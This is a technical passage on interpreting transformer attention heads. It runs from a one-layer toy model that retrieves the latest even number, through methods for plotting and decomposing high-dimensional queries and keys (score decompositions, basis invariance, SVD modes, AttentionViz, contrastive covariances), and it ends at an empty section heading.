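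The embeddings of the numbers mostly fall in the upper half, and those of "+" all fall in the lower half. A "+" is therefore already in the part of the map that predicts even numbers before the head contributes anything. Its embedding depends only on the token and its position, so the information about which even number is correct comes from the value vectors. Their order in the plane matches the order of the zones, and adding the value of 6 to a "+" moves it into the zone for 6.

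This works only if the head is fairly selective. If it split its attention evenly between 2 and 6, its output would lie halfway between their values, and the sum might land in the zone for some other number. With more dimensions, a model could arrange the values so that mixtures of two even numbers stayed away from the rest.

### Tracing one sequence

Mahajne and Moldwin follow the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + through the whole model. The first "+" is at position 2, where the mask lets it attend only to the 4, the 1 and itself. The key of the 4 has the largest dot product with the query of the "+". The head's output is almost a copy of the 4's value, and adding it to the embedding of "+" gives a point in the zone for 4. The model predicts 4, which is the next token in the sequence.

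The second "+" is at position 7 and can attend to the whole sequence. The correct key is that of the 6 at position 4. It has to score higher than the keys of the 4 just before it, which is also even, and the 9 and 5 after it, which are more recent. It does, and this time the sum falls in the zone for 6. Nothing follows the "+" in the input, so the model has to generate this answer itself.

The head also runs at the other six positions, which hold numbers. Its output leaves them in the upper half of the map, where the top prediction is "+". That is the best guess because "+" has a probability of 0.3 after a number, while each individual number has a probability of only 0.064.

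### Splitting the score into four terms

The plots show that the head prefers even numbers and late positions. The algebra shows how it combines the two preferences and why they can conflict. Substituting the token and position embeddings, $x = t + p$, into the score and writing $W$ for the query-key matrix gives

$$\sqrt{d}\; s_{ij} = t_i^\top W t_j + t_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W t_j + p_i^\top W p_j$$

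*Momentum Attention* (2026) writes out the same split for a fixed set of position vectors. It names each term after the two things the term compares, with the query's part first.

| Term | What it compares | What it can do for a "+" query |
|---|---|---|
| Content–content | The query's token and the key's token | Score even numbers above odd ones |
| Content–position | The query's token and the key's position | Score late positions above early ones |
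| Position–content | The query's position and the key's token | Change the preference among tokens, depending on where the "+" is |
| Position–position | The two positions | Change the preference among positions, depending on where the "+" is |

Either of the terms that involve the key's position could produce the preference for recent numbers. The tight line of "+" queries suggests that the content–position term produces most of this preference, because a query's position barely changes where the query lies. One could check this by computing each of the four terms separately from the weights, whereas Mahajne and Moldwin plot only their sum.

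In other models the cross terms may contribute little. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted all four terms for BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, and found that the content–position and position–content terms looked nearly uniform. They argue that a word has little to do with its absolute position in a passage, so these terms mostly add noise. Removing them and changing how the model treats a special token at the start of the input raised the average score on a set of language tests from 83.0 to 84.5.

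The "+" model differs in two ways that could make the content–position term useful. Its task makes it useful for one token to attend more to late positions, and under its causal mask the latest visible position is always the most recent. A bidirectional model has no such mask, so attending more to late absolute positions wouldn't favour recent words.

For any one query, the four terms reduce to two. The content–content and position–content terms depend only on which token the key represents, and the other two depend only on where it is:

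$$s_{ij} = c_i(\text{token at } j) + r_i(j)$$

Twelve values of $c_i$ and eight of $r_i$ therefore determine a query's scores against all 96 keys. A late position adds the same amount to the scores of odd and even numbers, so the head cannot raise the scores of late positions only when the number is even.

A designer could avoid the restriction by building the rule into the model. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) does this with heads that find the matching keys and, if there are several, attend to the closest, so being close doesn't help a key that doesn't match. In an ordinary head, even numbers need a large enough lead in $c_i$ to outscore any odd number that comes after them.

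The softmax turns the sum of the two parts into a product, since $e^{c+r} = e^c e^r$. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this to separate a head's attention into a factor for content and a factor for position, which it calls the positional kernel. The separation is approximate there but exact in the "+" model.

### How large a lead even numbers need

The following illustrative calculation doesn't use the trained model's weights. Suppose each later position adds 3 to the score, all even numbers have the same content score, and all odd numbers have a lower one. We ignore the keys of "+".

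If every earlier position holds an even number, the latest one leads the others by 3, 6, 9 and so on. Its share of the attention is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-3} + e^{-6} + \dots} \approx 1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

The hardest case for the content score is an even number at position 0, odd numbers at positions 1 to 6 and a "+" at position 7. The odd number at position 6 gains 18 from being six positions later. A content-score lead of 18 would bring the even number level with it, and another 3 would give the even number the same advantage it would have over an earlier even number. A total lead of 21 therefore gives it 95% of the attention again.

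For the second "+" in the traced sequence, a lead of 21 works easily and a lead of 5 fails:

| Key | Score with a lead of 21 | Weight | Score with a lead of 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at position 0 | 21 | 0.000 | 5 | 0.000 |
| 1 at position 1 | 3 | 0.000 | 3 | 0.000 |
| 4 at position 3 | 30 | 0.047 | 14 | 0.013 |
| 6 at position 4 | 33 | 0.953 | 17 | 0.256 |
| 9 at position 5 | 15 | 0.000 | 15 | 0.035 |
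| 5 at position 6 | 18 | 0.000 | 18 | 0.696 |

With the smaller lead, the head attends mostly to the 5, which is odd but more recent. Its output at the first "+" would still be correct, because only one odd number follows the 4 there.

In general, if each position adds $g$ to the score and the window holds $T$ tokens, the lead has to be $g(T-1)$. A sharper preference for recent numbers or a longer window therefore requires a larger lead.

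| Added per position | Share of the latest even number | Lead needed, window of 8 | Window of 16 | Window of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 2 | 86% | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| 3 | 95% | 21 | 45 | 189 |
| 4 | 98% | 28 | 60 | 252 |

Lengthening the query cannot make up for too small a lead of the even numbers over the odd ones, because it multiplies that lead and the amount per position by the same factor. Their ratio depends on how the embeddings are arranged. With a window of eight, the lead along the query direction must equal the full distance between the embeddings of positions 0 and 7. The learned embeddings look suited to this, since the position embeddings span a short distance compared with the spread of the token embeddings.

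The even numbers also need similar content scores. If the content score of 4 exceeded that of 6 by more than 3, the 4 at position 3 would outscore the 6 at position 4, and the model would output the older number. The even numbers can therefore be far apart horizontally, but their content scores must be within 3 of each other, the amount that one position adds. An analyst could use any remaining differences to predict which pairs of numbers the model is most likely to confuse.

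Theoretical work on longer sequences shows the same trade-off. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) study when a softmax can imitate a head that puts all its attention on one key. They prove that if scores drop by at least $\gamma$ with each position away from the best key, the head's output differs from that key's value by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the size of the largest value. To make a head choose the latest of several equally good keys, they add a small term that rises with position, then multiply all the scores by a factor. In the version for a known sequence length, that factor grows in proportion to the length.

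A model with fixed weights cannot keep doing this as sequences get longer. Yang and colleagues cite Hahn's 2020 theorem about transformers with softmax attention, fixed weights, position vectors of limited size and no abrupt steps in the rest of the network. In such a model, the effect of changing one input token on any output shrinks in proportion to one over the sequence length. A model can still work well up to a fixed length, like the one with a window of eight.

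*Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) tested transformers at greater lengths on a related task, flip-flop language modelling. In this task, the model must store the number that follows a "write" instruction and output the last stored number after a "read" instruction. Numbers after an "ignore" instruction are distractors. The transformers were trained on sequences of 512 tokens in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and they made no errors on new sequences of that kind. When the share of "ignore" instructions rose to 98%, so that the last stored number was usually much further back, average accuracy was 90% at the same length and 84% at twice the length. Too small a lead would be expected to cause errors of this type, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

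### Choices in building such a model

The first choice is the task. A one-layer model can solve the "+" task because the number to retrieve can be identified by its parity, so its own embedding can make its key stand out. The flip-flop task is harder because only the preceding instruction distinguishes a stored number from a distractor. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) constructs a two-layer solution by hand, in which the first layer marks what follows a "write" instruction and the second retrieves the latest marked item. This solution uses seven embedding dimensions, and one of its constants equals the sequence length. The training data also matter. Adding more long runs of odd numbers to the "+" task would test the head at the distances where it needs the largest lead.

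Two-dimensional queries and keys can be plotted in full, but they leave little room for a second rule. Suppose another operator, "−", had to retrieve the latest odd number. In the learned embeddings, even numbers and late positions both lie towards the top, so a query that favoured odd numbers would tend to favour early positions too. The model would have to rearrange the embeddings while keeping the odd numbers apart. Mahajne and Moldwin expect two dimensions to be too few for more complex conditional rules.

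There are several ways to encode position. The "+" model learns one vector for each of its eight positions, which is simple but gives it nothing to use for a ninth. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, describes an alternative that also fits in two dimensions. To select position $a$, the head uses

$$q = (a, 1), \qquad k_j = (2j, -j^2), \qquad q \cdot k_j = 2aj - j^2 = a^2 - (j-a)^2$$

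The keys lie on a parabola, and the dot product is highest at $j = a$ and at least 1 lower at every other position. This construction works for any sequence length, but the coordinates grow with the square of the position.

A one-layer model can't do this task without some form of positional encoding. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a causal head can compute positions without one, because the number of visible tokens depends on the query's position. But the result is in the head's output, so only later layers can use it. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys, would help a single layer, although one fixed plot would no longer show all the scores.

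The last choice is to omit normalisation. Mahajne and Moldwin had good reason to do this, because LayerNorm would leave a two-dimensional model with only two possible vectors. Omitting it also keeps the four-term split exact. With normalisation, the token and position would share one divisor, so the effect of a position would depend on the token there.

LayerNorm is less destructive in three dimensions, because it maps vectors to a circle. Suppose a one-layer, attention-only model reads two tokens from a vocabulary of five and normalises each token embedding before adding the position. Each token is then an angle, and an input is a pair of angles. Every possible pair, including those between the actual tokens, can be plotted as a point on a square with its opposite edges joined and coloured by the model's prediction. This makes the whole model as visible as the model for the "+" task.

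Its plots explain much less. The task was to memorise an arbitrary table that assigns a next token to each of the 25 pairs, and the boundaries between the predictions were intricate. For each of the three heads, one can plot the attention on the first token as a function of the two angles. The line where the head splits its attention evenly is the zero line of a trigonometric polynomial with 11 terms and 9 free parameters, so it can take many shapes. Each head's pattern is easy to draw, but the patterns together don't reveal a recognisable procedure.

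The heads also did not divide the table among themselves in any consistent way. Varying how much each head contributed gave different results for different random initializations. Sometimes one head accounted for a group of answers, sometimes two did so together, and sometimes no pattern appeared. Training the heads one after another, so that each could learn what the earlier ones had missed, gave worse results than training them together.

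The most likely reason for the difference is the task. Grouping tokens helps the model apply a rule about even numbers, and an analyst can recognise the groups, but an arbitrary table has no such groups. Seeing all of a model's vectors therefore does not guarantee a short explanation of what it does.

### Limits of the study

Mahajne and Moldwin often describe the query-key plot in terms of closeness. The even-number keys are in the region closest to the "+" queries, and keys at later positions are closer than those at earlier ones. Closer keys happen to have higher scores in this plot, but the head computes dot products rather than distances. The shaded plots and the grids avoid this problem because they show the dot products.

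The study covers one model trained from one random start. Because the score is additive, any head of this kind must favor even numbers strongly enough to outweigh its preference for late positions. Other features, such as the exact order of the even numbers across the plane, may be specific to this training run, and a different run might solve the task with another algorithm. The model has only one layer and one head, so it cannot be used to study how heads combine, and Mahajne and Moldwin expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

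They also didn't intervene on the model by changing a vector to see whether the prediction changed as the explanation implies. They only plotted what the model computes and checked that its steps lead to the right answers. One simple test would be to swap the position embeddings of the 4 and the 6 at positions 3 and 4 in the traced sequence. If the ladder makes the head prefer the later number, the model should then answer the second "+" with 4. Another test would be to give the model an even number followed by six odd numbers and a "+". Such sequences are too rare in the training data for the average error to show whether the model gets them right.

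## Plotting heads with more than two dimensions

Heads in language models commonly have 64 or 128 dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot of their queries and keys leaves out most of each vector. The analyst has to choose what to show, and a poor choice can hide the structure that explains a head's attention or suggest structure unrelated to it.

In a one-layer model an analyst can list every query and key, as Mahajne and Moldwin did. In deeper layers the same word has a different query in every sentence, so the analyst runs the model on many texts and records a sample of queries and keys. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early tool for plotting queries and keys together, used 200 sentences per dataset, which gave about 10,000 points per head.

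The analyst next puts the queries and keys in one space, shifting or rescaling them if that makes them easier to compare, and reduces the coordinates to two or three. The analyst plots queries and keys in different colours, then recolours the points by token, by category (digits, verbs, names) and by position to help name the groups. Finally, the analyst compares the plot with the true scores, computed from all the coordinates.

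### Shifting the keys or the queries

Adding the same vector to every key leaves attention unchanged, as noted earlier, but adding one to every query can change it. The table uses the query (2, 1) and the four keys from earlier, and adds (−2, 1) first to the keys and then to the query.

| Change | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ | $k_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Add (−2, 1) to every key | 5 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
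| Add (−2, 1) to every query | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Shifting the keys lowers every dot product by 3, so the attention weights stay the same. Shifting the query makes $k_3$ the winner. In general,

$$(q + v) \cdot k_j = q \cdot k_j + v \cdot k_j$$

and the last term differs from key to key. It acts as a fixed bonus for each key, whatever the query. If all of a head's queries share a large common component, the head has standing preferences among keys, and an analyst who centres the queries removes those preferences from the plot.

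Many models add constant vectors, called biases, to their queries and keys. A query bias favours some keys over others, but a key bias has no effect on attention unless the model rotates its keys.

In many heads the queries and keys form two separate clouds. Yeh and colleagues shift all the keys by the same vector so that both clouds have the same centre, which makes it easier to see which queries and keys belong together. This shift doesn't change the attention weights, so whether the clouds overlap in a plot is not by itself evidence about attention.

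### Stretching the space

An analyst can also apply any invertible matrix $M$ to the keys and undo it by applying the inverse transpose to the queries:

$$(M^{-\top} q) \cdot (M k) = q \cdot k$$

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that the equality is exact as long as the biases go through the same maps. For example, $M$ = diag(10, 0.1) multiplies each key's first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1. Each query's coordinates are divided by the same factors, so the query (3, 4) becomes (0.3, 40).

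| Key | Dot product with (3, 4) | Key after the map | Dot product with (0.3, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | (10, 0) | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (6, 0.08) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 0.1) | 4 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | (−6, 0.08) | 1.4 |

Every score is the same, but the geometry is very different. The original keys all have length 1, while the new lengths range from 0.1 to 10. A cloud of keys filling the unit circle would become 20 wide and 0.2 high, which looks like a line on the page. The nearest neighbour of (0.6, 0.8) in the table was (0, 1), but after the map it is the key that started at (1, 0).

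Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that two sets of weights related in this way compute the same function, so anything that differs between them is a property of the particular weights rather than of the function. The lengths of keys, the angles between them, their nearest neighbours and their directions of greatest variance can all differ. Some geometric facts are the same for both sets of weights, such as whether one key lies inside the convex hull of others, or whether a straight line separates two groups of keys.

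Fewer maps preserve the scores when a head uses rotary position embeddings. These embeddings divide the coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair at its own speed, so a map that preserves the scores at every distance must commute with all the rotations. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, and Yao and colleagues both find that such a map can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. The map can no longer apply diag(10, 0.1) within a pair, but it can still stretch one whole pair by a factor of 10 and shrink another by the same factor, so lengths and angles remain ambiguous.

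Many recent models also let several query heads share one set of keys. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that all query heads in such a group must share one map. An analyst who stretches the shared keys to suit one head has to adjust the other heads' queries as well.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model, but they argue that attributing the geometry to anything more general requires finding it again across random seeds and training runs. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, does make some arrangements more likely than others. If both weight matrices of a two-dimensional head are the identity, the map above raises the sum of their squared entries from 4 to about 200. A model trained with weight decay is unlikely to end up in such a lopsided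 arrangement, although milder stretches add little to the penalty and rotations don't change it.

### When keys cluster

*KeyDiff* (2025) proposes saving memory by discarding stored keys that have high cosine similarity to other keys. In the models it examines, most keys lie within a small angle of the average key, and most queries lie within a small angle of the average query. The cosine between the two averages is negative in every head. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) also describes tight clusters of queries and keys on opposite sides of the origin.

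Yao and colleagues use *KeyDiff* as their main example of the problem. They don't dispute that the method works, but its rule could discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. Shifting every key by the same vector also changes the cosines without changing attention. For example, adding (10, 0) to every key on the unit circle puts them all within 6 degrees of their average direction. The cosine between the averages stays negative under any change of basis, because its sign is that of a dot product, but shifting the keys can make it positive. Attention depends on how individual keys differ from the average, as the first token's key often does.

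A claim that keys cluster is safer when it concerns their effect on scores. Replacing key $k_1$ with $k_2$ changes a query's dot product by $q \cdot (k_1 - k_2)$. Yao and colleagues square this change and average it over the head's actual queries, which gives a distance between keys:

$$\text{distance}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q \cdot \delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top \Omega\, \delta, \qquad \text{with } \delta = k_1 - k_2 \text{ and } \Omega = \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]$$

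Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over queries. Any map of the keys changes $\Omega$ in the opposite way, so the distance stays the same. Suppose $\Omega$ is the identity before the stretch in the example. The squared distance between (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) is then 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. After the stretch, $\Omega$ is diag(0.01, 100) and the keys are (6, 0.08) and (0, 0.1), so the squared distance is still 0.01 × 36 + 100 × 0.0004 = 0.40.

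*OpenAttention* (2026) uses this distance to speed up attention. It transforms the keys so that ordinary distance between them matches the expected difference in their scores, then groups the keys and stores an average for each group. In its validation test, this scored 86.30, against 85.42 for clustering the untransformed keys and 84.37 for grouping tokens by position. The small gain over untransformed keys suggests that the raw geometry of trained keys is often a usable guide, though nothing guarantees it.

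The same transformation, which multiplies the keys by $\Omega^{1/2}$ and the queries by $\Omega^{-1/2}$, gives a better plot. It leaves every score unchanged and makes the distance between two keys equal to the typical difference between their dot products with a query. Keys that form a tight group in this plot therefore receive similar scores from most queries. But the plot depends on the texts the queries came from, so keys in the same group may receive different scores on other kinds of text.

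### Singular vectors as axes

An analyst can also start from the query-key matrix, which is the same in every basis of the head. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, break it into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{n=1}^{d} \sigma_n u_n v_n^\top, \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{n=1}^{d} \sigma_n \,(x_i \cdot u_n)(x_j \cdot v_n)$$

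The $u_n$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream that matter for queries, the $v_n$ are perpendicular directions that matter for keys, and the singular values $\sigma_n$ are non-negative weights. Pan and colleagues call each triple a mode. Scores are high when the query token has a large component along $u_n$ and the key token has a large component of the same sign along $v_n$. *SVD-Attention* (2026) points out that the query and key directions generally differ.

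The modes supply natural axes for a plot. Each query has coordinates $\sqrt{\sigma_n}\,(x_i \cdot u_n)$, and each key has coordinates $\sqrt{\sigma_n}\,(x_j \cdot v_n)$. These coordinates preserve the dot products between queries and keys. If no two singular values are equal, two models that differ only by a stretch inside the head produce the same plot, apart from reflections.

We can also compare $u_n$ with $v_n$, since both directions lie in the residual stream and their cosine doesn't depend on the head's basis. A high cosine means that tokens attend to similar tokens. Pan and colleagues averaged these cosines, weighted by singular value, in transformers that process images. The average was high in early layers and fell in later ones, though in some models it rose again near the end. They had already measured attention directly on 2,001 images that each show one odd object among similar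 ones. In most models, tokens attended mainly to the same kind of object in early layers, and more to other objects and the background in later layers.

Their decomposition omits the biases, on the grounds that a bias doesn't depend on the input. The query bias still affects attention, because its dot product with the key varies from key to key. Elhage and colleagues handle this by adding to the residual stream a coordinate that always equals 1, so that the biases become ordinary weights. *Beyond Components* (2025) does this before computing the singular vectors.

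The decomposition is also ambiguous. Changing the matrix so that all of one query's scores shift by the same amount has no effect on attention, but it can change the singular vectors. Bento expects weight decay to keep such components small. The decomposition also depends on lengths and angles in the residual stream. In a model without normalisation, such as Mahajne and Moldwin's, one could stretch the residual stream, compensate in all the weights that read from it or write to it, and get different singular vectors for the same function.

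The analyst still has to pick two modes to draw, and should choose them by their contributions on real inputs, not just by their singular values. A mode with a small $\sigma_n$ can still matter if the tokens have large components along $u_n$ and $v_n$. In an image model trained with labels, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found the interactions concentrated in a few of the modes with the largest singular values, but language models can behave differently. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined heads that help GPT-2 and Pythia-160M identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. For each attended token, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from its score and split the difference by mode. The largest contributions often came from modes with some of the smallest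 singular values.

In Pythia, one to four modes were typically enough to reach the full difference. This count somewhat understates how many modes matter, because some can contribute negative amounts, so a few large positive terms may reach the total even when sizeable positive and negative terms are left out. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the difference was no longer concentrated in a few modes. The particular directions therefore matter, and a plot of two or three well-chosen modes can sometimes show most of what selects a token.

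Franco and colleagues also asked whether a mode corresponds to a feature, a property that the model represents as a direction. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, whose head had to attend whenever one feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token. After training, only one singular value was large, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. They prove that the match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions. When features are correlated, the singular vectors tilt away from them by an amount that depends on the correlations. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular, so they cannot match a set of features that are not perpendicular. When there were more features of interest than head dimensions, some features had to share a mode. The axes from this decomposition are therefore reliable for computing scores, but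 they may not match what the head represents.

### What AttentionViz found

Yeh and colleagues work with the queries and keys themselves. They align the centres of the two clouds, then multiply all queries by a number $c$ and divide all keys by it, which again leaves attention unchanged. They choose $c$ so that distance tracks the dot product as closely as possible, with most weight on pairs that are close together. This scaling can correct a difference in overall size between queries and keys but cannot undo a stretch like diag(10, 0.1).

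Cosine distance and dot product corresponded fairly well, with an average rank correlation of −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2 on the same text. A correlation of −1 would mean that a shorter distance always goes with a higher dot product. The distances appear to have been calculated from the full vectors, so these correlations don't establish how well the two-dimensional plots preserve the relation.

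All the models had 144 heads, and the tool shows a small plot of each. Several shapes went with particular attention patterns:

| Shape in the plot | Attention pattern |
|---|---|
| Spiral, with position increasing towards the inside | Tokens attend by position, for example to the next token |
| Many small clumps | Also positional, often more tightly so |
| Queries and keys largely overlapping | Tokens attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word |
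| Layered bands of queries and keys | Tokens attend to the start, middle and end of the text |

The bands appeared only in some later layers of BERT, on a dataset in which the model compares two sentences. Colour was essential for recognising the positional patterns. One scheme coloured tokens by their position modulo 5, so an offset of one position showed up as a consistent pairing of colours.

In an image model, the plots showed one head that arranged patches by brightness and another that arranged them by hue. In GPT-2, keys were longer than queries by 4.59 on average, whereas in BERT queries were longer by 0.41. None of the researchers Yeh and colleagues interviewed could explain the gap. The gap cannot itself affect attention, because rescaling the queries and keys can remove it without changing their dot products, but it may reflect how training went.

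The interviewed researchers liked seeing every head at once, and they noticed the spirals immediately. They wondered how much of the structure came purely from position, and suggested altering or removing the position embeddings to find out. One was sceptical of shapes produced by methods that distort distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

AttentionViz offers three ways of flattening the vectors, and they treat dot products very differently. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and drops the rest. Each dot product then splits into two parts:

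$$q \cdot k = q_{\text{shown}} \cdot k_{\text{shown}} + q_{\text{dropped}} \cdot k_{\text{dropped}}$$

An analyst can draw level lines for the first part, as in a two-dimensional model, and compute the second part to see how much the plot leaves out. But PCA usually subtracts the average of all the points, including the queries, and shifting the queries changes attention. To read dot products correctly, the analyst has to mark where the original zero point falls in the plot and measure each query from there.

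PCA also keeps the directions with the most variance, which may have little effect on scores. Suppose the keys range from −5 to 5 along one axis and only from 0 to 1 along another, and the query is (0.1, 10). Moving a key across its full range changes its dot product with the query by 1 along the first axis and by 10 along the second. PCA on the keys would keep the first axis. Transforming the keys with $\Omega^{1/2}$ beforehand fixes this, because variance then measures the effect on scores. Another option is to choose axes by contrasting matched and unmatched keys, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does.

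The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep near neighbours together. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to match those probabilities. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours and lays it out. Both can separate groups that overlap in a PCA plot, but the axes have no meaning, the gaps between groups are unreliable, and the result varies with the settings. The plot also has no zero point from which to draw a query, so dot products can't be read from it, and closeness at best suggests a high score.

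Even that fails when keys differ in length, since a long key can have the highest score despite being far from the query. Adding one coordinate before the reduction solves this part of the problem. If $L$ is the length of the longest key, give each key the extra coordinate $\sqrt{L^2 - \lVert k \rVert^2}$ and each query an extra 0. The dot products don't change, but all keys now have length $L$, so the nearest key to a query is always the one with the highest score, and a neighbour-based method at least starts from the right neighbours. In the four-key example, the distances from (2, 1) become 2.24, 3.32, 3.32 and 4.80, in the same order as the dot products 8, 5, 5 and −1.

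PCA and singular vectors are better for explaining attention scores, while t-SNE and UMAP are better for finding groups to investigate.

### Checking a plot against the scores

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies heads that help a language model keep track of how much remains of a target length. In a joint plot of the keys and queries on their first three principal components, the keys for a given length align best with the queries at the matching position. The paper had already found the same alignment in the cosines between queries and keys. A change of basis can alter the angle between a query and a key, and therefore the cosine, so the attention scores would confirm the alignment most directly.

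The simplest check is whether, for each query on new inputs, the key with the highest dot product in the plot is also the one the head attends to most. The check should compare only keys from the same input, because a query can't attend to keys from other inputs. A correlation over all pairs, like the one Yeh and colleagues report, can be high even if the plot often gives the wrong top key for individual queries.

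The gap between the selected key's score and the next-highest score gives a finer measure because, like the dot product, it splits into a part from the plotted dimensions and a part from the omitted ones. If the total gap is 5 and the plotted plane contributes 4, the plot accounts for most of the selection. If the plane contributes only 0.5, most of the gap comes from the omitted dimensions, however clear the clusters look.

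One more check is to apply a random invertible map to the keys, undo it in the queries and draw the plot again. The attention pattern does not change, so any grouping that disappears depended on the choice of basis.

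## Finding out what the clusters stand for

Colouring the points in a plot suggests names for its clusters, but several names can fit the same plot. In a plot of words from lists, the fruits might form a group because the head compares categories, or only because the fruits came early in most of the lists. To choose between these names, an analyst has to find out which property raises the score when a key and a query match on it. Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a way to measure this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*.

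### Subtracting one average from another

The method uses the outer product $q k^\top$, a table that holds the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. The analyst chooses a property, such as colour, and collects two sets of query-key pairs. In the first set the key's token has the colour that the query asks for, and in the second it has a different one. The contrastive covariance is the average outer product over the first set minus the average over the second:

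$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

To see why the difference isolates the property, suppose that each token has two properties, written as vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that a query asks for the values $z_1^*$ and $z_2^*$. If the properties make separate contributions to queries and keys, then

$$q = Q_1 z_1^* + Q_2 z_2^*, \qquad k = K_1 z_1 + K_2 z_2$$

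and the outer product has four terms. Two of them combine one property of the query with the other property of the key. They average to zero if the properties vary independently and each has an average of zero. The term for the second property has the same average in both sets, provided the analyst chose the pairs without regard to that property, so the subtraction removes it. Only the first property remains:

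$$\Delta C = Q_1 \Big( \mathbb{E}[z_1^* z_1^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[z_1^* z_1^\top \mid \text{no match}] \Big) K_1^\top$$

The columns of this matrix are combinations of the columns of $Q_1$, the directions in which the property moves a query, and its rows are combinations of the directions in which the property moves a key. The singular value decomposition therefore gives a query subspace from the left singular vectors and a key subspace from the right. The rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values, is the number of dimensions in which the head compares the property. Noise in real data makes all the singular values non-zero, so Lee and colleagues count how many they need to reach 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

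The singular vectors of the full query-key matrix can mix several properties. The contrast first removes the other properties, but only to the extent that the pairs balance them. If red items usually came early in a list and the head also compared positions, the contrast for colour would include some information about position. An analyst therefore needs prompts that vary one property and balance the rest.

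### A case with two binary properties

Let colour be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let shape be +1 for round and −1 for square. Suppose a two-dimensional head computes

$$q = \text{colour} \cdot (2, 0) + \text{shape} \cdot (1, 1), \qquad k = \text{colour} \cdot (1, -1) + \text{shape} \cdot (0, 2)$$

| Colour and shape | Query that asks for them | Key of an item that has them |
|---|---|---|
| Red, round | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
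| Red, square | (1, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Blue, round | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Blue, square | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Each property adds 2 to the dot product if it matches and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. The query for a red, round item gives 4 with the key that shares both properties, 0 with a key that shares one and −4 with a key that shares neither.

There are eight query-key pairs with the same colour and eight with different colours. Averaging the outer products over each set and subtracting gives

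$$\Delta C_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = 4 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Shape no longer contributes to the matrix, which has rank 1. Its query direction (1, 0) and key direction (1, −1) are the directions that colour had in the construction. The same calculation for shape gives (1, 1) for queries and (0, 1) for keys. The two colour directions are 45 degrees apart, so an analyst who looked for a single colour direction shared by queries and keys would get at least one of them wrong.

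The example also predicts the effect of swapping a property between two keys. Suppose the query is for a red, round item, and the context contains one such item and a blue, square one. If we swap only their colours, each item matches the query on one property, so both dot products are 0 and the items share the attention equally. The attention moves to the originally blue, square item only if we swap their shapes as well.

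### A toy model with known properties

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a model whose properties they had chosen. The model reads 16 items, each with two hidden properties and one of ten labels. A final vector, the selector, carries the property values of one item, and the model must output that item's label. It has 32-dimensional embeddings and a single attention head of dimension 8 or 16. It reached 99% accuracy in every setting but one, where it reached about 85%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

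Each property is a string of bits in one version of the task and a set of continuous random numbers in the other. Varying the number of bits or coordinates changes how many dimensions the head needs. The method recovered the expected rank as long as the two properties together needed no more dimensions than the head had. For a property of three bits, which has eight possible values, the vectors in the recovered subspace lay at the corners of a cube.

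Lee and colleagues then swapped the coordinates of the selected item's key and another item's key within the recovered subspaces. When they did this for both properties, all the attention moved to the other item.

This result is most informative when the subspaces fill only part of the head. If the two properties together need all of an 8-dimensional head, swapping both sets of coordinates swaps the two keys entirely, so the attention must swap too. For the same reason, random subspaces of the same size also worked better as the properties came closer to filling the head.

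### When the properties do not fit

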